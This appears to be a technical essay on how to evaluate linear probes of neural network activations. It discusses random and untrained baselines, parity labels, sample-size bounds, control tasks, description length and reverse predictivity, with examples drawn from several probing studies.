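To reach an average R² of 0.9 on the 4-parities, a random layer needs at least 0.9 × 27,405, or about 24,700 units, which is 48 times the width of the trained layer. The same approximation suggests that a real ReLU layer would need about 150,000 units, or 300 times the trained layer's width, because its features also correlate with parities of six or more bits. A researcher can widen the baseline by concatenating the activations of many untrained copies, each with its own random weights.

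The gap in labelled examples is larger. With a squared penalty, a probe on an untrained layer of any width needs at least 24,700 examples to reach the same R². If the trained units depended only on the four relevant bits, the layer would have 16 possible activation vectors, and a random sample would contain all of them after about 54 examples on average. Trained units also put some weight on the other 26 bits, so the actual number would be higher.

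The test needs the randomly picked labels because the counting bound applies to trained networks too. Averaged over all 27,405 of the 4-parities, the trained layer can't explain more than 1.9% of the variance either. A much higher average on a hundred random 4-parities would mean that the bits are not balanced and independent, or that the test set overlaps with the training set.

In the scrambled copies, each unit's input weights need their own shuffle. If a researcher shuffles every unit's weights in the same way, this only relabels the inputs, and the scrambled network still computes a 4-parity, but of four different bits. With separate shuffles, the scrambled copies test whether the trained network's unusual weight sizes are enough to explain the score.

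*No Training Required* recommends comparing encoders with the same classifier, settings and number of dimensions. The penalty on the weights should be an exception, because a fixed penalty put the untrained DINOv3 at a disadvantage. It is fairer to search the same range of penalties for each encoder and use the value that works best on separate data.

Using only one untrained copy can also be misleading. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, probes the language model Qwen3-4B for the type of fault in a machine. The trained model scored 0.45. One untrained copy scored 0.52 at the layer that cross-validation selected, but the average over three untrained copies was 0.45, with a spread of 0.06. Someone who tested only that one copy might have concluded that training made the fault type harder to read.

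### How many examples a probe needs

Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier has a 50% chance of perfectly separating randomly labeled examples when there are twice as many examples as weights. For a probe on 5,120 activations, that is about 10,200 examples. Marks used only 2,400 training texts, so perfect training accuracy would not have been evidence that the activations encode the label.

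*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) proved that logistic regression has a similar sharp threshold when the labels do depend on the activations. Above a certain number of features per example, some weighted sum of the features separates the two classes perfectly. Training without a penalty can then always lower the loss by making the weights larger, so there is no finite solution. According to *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020), the threshold depends on the number of features per example and the strength of the signal, but not on how the features correlate. With too few examples to meet the threshold, the result depends heavily on the penalty and on when training stops.

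A probe needs more examples to score well on new inputs. For a least-squares probe with p activations, n examples and no penalty, the share of variance left unexplained on new inputs is roughly n/(n − p) times what it would be with unlimited data. If the best possible probe on 5,120 activations has an R² of 0.80, then 10,240 examples give about 0.60 and 51,200 give about 0.78. A well-chosen penalty reduces this drop in R², but ten examples per activation is a sensible target.

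For a hard label, the untrained baseline may need far more examples than the trained network's probe. The 4-parities of 100 bits would take millions of examples, however wide the random network is. A dataset can therefore be large enough for the trained network's probe but too small to show whether a wider random network would have succeeded. Plotting both scores against the number of examples makes this visible.

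Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, choose the sample size from a pilot study. They run both probes on a small dataset and use a generalization bound to find how many training examples would keep the error below half the difference between the scores. They then repeatedly resample the test data to estimate how often a significance test would detect the difference, and aim for at least 80%.

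The bound gives 40,000 examples for an error of 0.05 with 4,096 activations, but this figure comes from a counting mistake. Each weight is a 32-bit number, so 4,097 weights can form (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ different probes. Zhu and colleagues multiplied 2³² by 4,097 instead of raising it to that power. With the correct count, the bound requires about 73 million examples, which is too many to be useful. Their experiments did detect the differences reliably at the recommended sizes, and 40,000 happens to be close to ten examples per activation. The pilot study and the resampling are still good advice, but the bound doesn't guarantee the result.

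The test set also affects how precisely we can measure a probe's accuracy. Marks tested on about 600 texts. If the texts were independent, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, but they were not, because each statement was paired with its negation.

### Keeping related items together

The random split probably pushed some scores below chance in Marks's scrambled control, partly because it could put a statement and its negation in different sets. One commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggested drawing both the training and test sets with replacement from the full dataset. That removes the bias against the probe, but it lets the same text appear in both sets.

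It is safer to split by group, as He and colleagues did, and to keep all versions of a statement in the same set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter split for one of its datasets, testing each probe on a type of scenario missing from its training data. The groups should not determine the label, though. If every text about Canada has the same parity, holding out Canada changes the balance of the labels as well as the topic.

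When the inputs are synthetic, the researcher can generate the test set separately. Thirty random bits give about a billion possible inputs, so the test set will rarely repeat a training input exactly. Four binary attributes give 16 combinations, and a probe will have seen all of them in training. Its test score then shows that it can tell the combinations apart in new texts, but not that it would handle a new combination.

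### Labels that a model has a reason to compute

The product of four arbitrary attributes is useful to few language models. Negated sentiment is a more natural label, since "not wonderful" is negative and "not terrible" is positive. The label is the XOR of the adjective's polarity and the presence of "not". Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, probed the language model Gemma 3 1B for this label. Accuracy was exactly 50% on the input embeddings and rose unevenly to 100% by layer 8. For sentiment without negation, accuracy was already 100% on the embeddings.

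Theory predicts the 50%, because Leung averaged the activations over all the words, and an average of word embeddings is a linear function of which words occur. But Leung did not run an untrained baseline, and this comparison cannot replace one. A random layer can represent a single XOR, so an untrained Gemma might also have improved with depth. The probe had only 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts, and shuffling the labels brought it close to chance.

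A much larger parity appears in models that track rearrangements. Suppose three objects stand in a row and someone rearranges them 100 times. Each rearrangement is equivalent to an even or an odd number of swaps, and the final order is an odd rearrangement of the original if an odd number of the steps were odd. So the parity of the final order is a 100-parity, with one bit for each step.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, generated a million such sequences, and did the same for five objects. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M and other models to predict the order after every step, using 90% of the sequences for training and the rest for analysis. Each model learned one of two solutions.

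In one solution, each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements into groups twice as long, so a few layers can cover the whole sequence. The other solution first computes the parity of the sequence, then works out the rest of the answer by a similar doubling process. Even the order of the training data could determine which solution a model learned.

| Measurement | Doubling only | Parity first |
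|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for parity | fails in every layer, or succeeds only in the last | succeeds from early intermediate layers |
| Highest-scoring parity head, three objects | 3% | 90% |
| Longest sequences handled reliably | same length for parity and full order | longer for parity than for full order |

A parity head is an attention head that attends much more to odd rearrangements than to even ones. Its score is the share of sequence lengths at which it does so. In the parity-first models, a probe for the full order assigned a probability of about one third to the correct order at around the second layer. This is the expected probability if the layer encodes only parity, since three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity.

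Li and colleagues also replaced the models' activations with activations from another sequence. In the parity-first models, some of these replacements made the model predict an order with the wrong parity. So these models use parity, which probing alone couldn't have shown.

No probe was run on an untrained or scrambled network. The nearest control is the models that learned only the doubling solution. They have the same architecture and learned the same task, but parity isn't linearly readable from their early layers, so neither the architecture nor success at the task is enough to make it readable there. A probe on an untrained network would probably also fail on long sequences. The counting bound doesn't guarantee this, because there is only one parity of all 100 steps, but it would be easy to check.

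The result also shows that gradient descent can learn a very large parity if the task includes intermediate predictions. The model has to predict the order after each step, which probably works like a staircase. Both kinds of model did learn to handle longer sequences as training went on.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use a control task to address the possibility that a probe learns the label by itself. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorizing words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

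They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the random one, which is a strong argument for the linear probe. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer scored slightly lower than the first on the real task, at 96.6%, but had higher selectivity, at 31.4. The first layer may have done better only because it makes individual words easier to recognize.

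A control task therefore helps detect a probe that memorizes, but it doesn't show whether training made the label readable, because an untrained network can preserve the identity of every word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that random labels don't resemble language, since the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially on a random model, so this accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe.

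For hard labels, randomly picked parities are a better control because they have the same form as the target and differ only in which attributes they multiply.

### Description length

Description-length probing measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) compared two versions, which gave similar results. In the online version, which is easier to implement, the probe trains on the first 0.1% of the labels and then predicts the next 0.1%. It then trains again on all the labels so far and predicts a block about twice as large, repeating this until the data run out. The description length is the probe's log loss in bits, summed over the blocks, so it is short when the probe learns from few examples.

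On parts of speech, ELMo's first layer gave 97.8% accuracy, and a version with random weights in every layer above the word embeddings gave 95.7%. The description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, compared with 462 for the embeddings alone. The difference between the two versions is clearer in bits than in accuracy because both accuracies are close to the maximum. The random version kept ELMo's trained embeddings, so it isn't an untrained baseline, and the comparison measures only what training the upper layers adds.

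Description length also depends on the size of the dataset. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compare two representations for predicting a parity, a noisy copy of the label and the raw bits. The noisy copy is better when there are few examples, but the raw bits are better when there are many, because an algorithm that solves linear equations can then work out the parity exactly from them.

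Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target loss and count how many examples a probe needs to reach it. This count is a natural unit for the fifth step of the procedure. However, a linear probe on a narrow random layer may never reach the target, however many examples it gets. In that case, only the extra width gives a finite number.

Part of the problem may be the datasets rather than the probes. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 datasets used to probe for grammar and meaning. In one part-of-speech dataset, a probe could get almost 90% of the test items right by memorizing, because each of those words appeared in the training data with only the correct label.

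They removed these items and compared BERT, a trained language model, with a randomly initialized copy. They reported that a linear probe's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80% on BERT and from about 63% to 26% on the random copy. Memorization therefore explained much of the random network's score. The remaining items are also harder in general, so the new gap of 54 points doesn't represent the whole dataset. A few datasets, such as one about working out what a pronoun refers to, still had no clear gap.

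Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that description length isn't inherently better than accuracy for simple probes on large datasets, because the length of the probe's description then depends mainly on its number of weights and is the same for both networks. This is a good reason to clean the data first. Their argument applies less to small datasets, where the online method also measures how quickly each probe learns. Neither cleaning the data nor measuring description length can show whether the network learned the label or computes it as a by-product.

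### How much of the representation the label explains

Kutluozen and colleagues first prove that smooth labels can be read from random features. They take a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, and a label in the class of functions the kernel can represent. If random features reproduce the kernel as their number grows, then for any desired accuracy, some finite number of them is enough to read the label that accurately with high probability.

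The theorem doesn't give the number of features required. With a suitable kernel it also covers parities, but the counting bound shows that they require an impractically large number. A hard label is therefore one for which the theorem's guarantee is useless at realistic widths.

For other labels, they propose three measurements:

- Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the labels can predict.
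- Spectral concentration is the same share for only the directions in which the activations vary most, after rescaling these to equal variance. The number of directions equals the number of independent labels.
- Transfer is how well a probe trained under one condition works under another, such as a different drawing style.

They tested these in a simulation with two hidden numbers. A fixed random map turned the numbers into 256 cosine features, the input to a network of width 1,024. Probes recovered the hidden numbers almost perfectly whether or not the network was trained. Reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a trained one and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay. Weight decay penalizes large readout weights, which favors strong representations of the two numbers.

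On the synthetic scenes, DINOv3's reverse predictivity for the positions of people and animals was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for a network with random weights. No set of 12 positions could explain all the variance in a layer of this kind, so the researchers calculated the highest possible value. In one drawing style, DINOv3 reached 35% of that maximum and the random network reached 5%. When a probe trained on one style was tested on the other, its average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network.

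The trained network doesn't always score higher on these measurements. On two standard image benchmarks, the labels were easier to read from the trained encoder than from its random counterpart, but the trained encoder had lower reverse predictivity. Positions can also be read more accurately from larger versions of DINOv3, even though they account for less of the variance. A low value means that the labels aren't the main content of the layer, but the network may still have learned them.

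Reverse predictivity would complement a hard-label test because it could help to identify by-products. Suppose training on some other task made the 512 units compute varied functions of the same four bits. If the activations' variance were spread evenly over the bits' 15 non-constant parities, a probe could read x₁x₂x₃x₄ perfectly, but the label would explain only 7% of the variance. A much larger share would suggest that training favoured this parity over the other 14. A small share would not rule that out, since a network can rely on a direction in which its activations vary very little.
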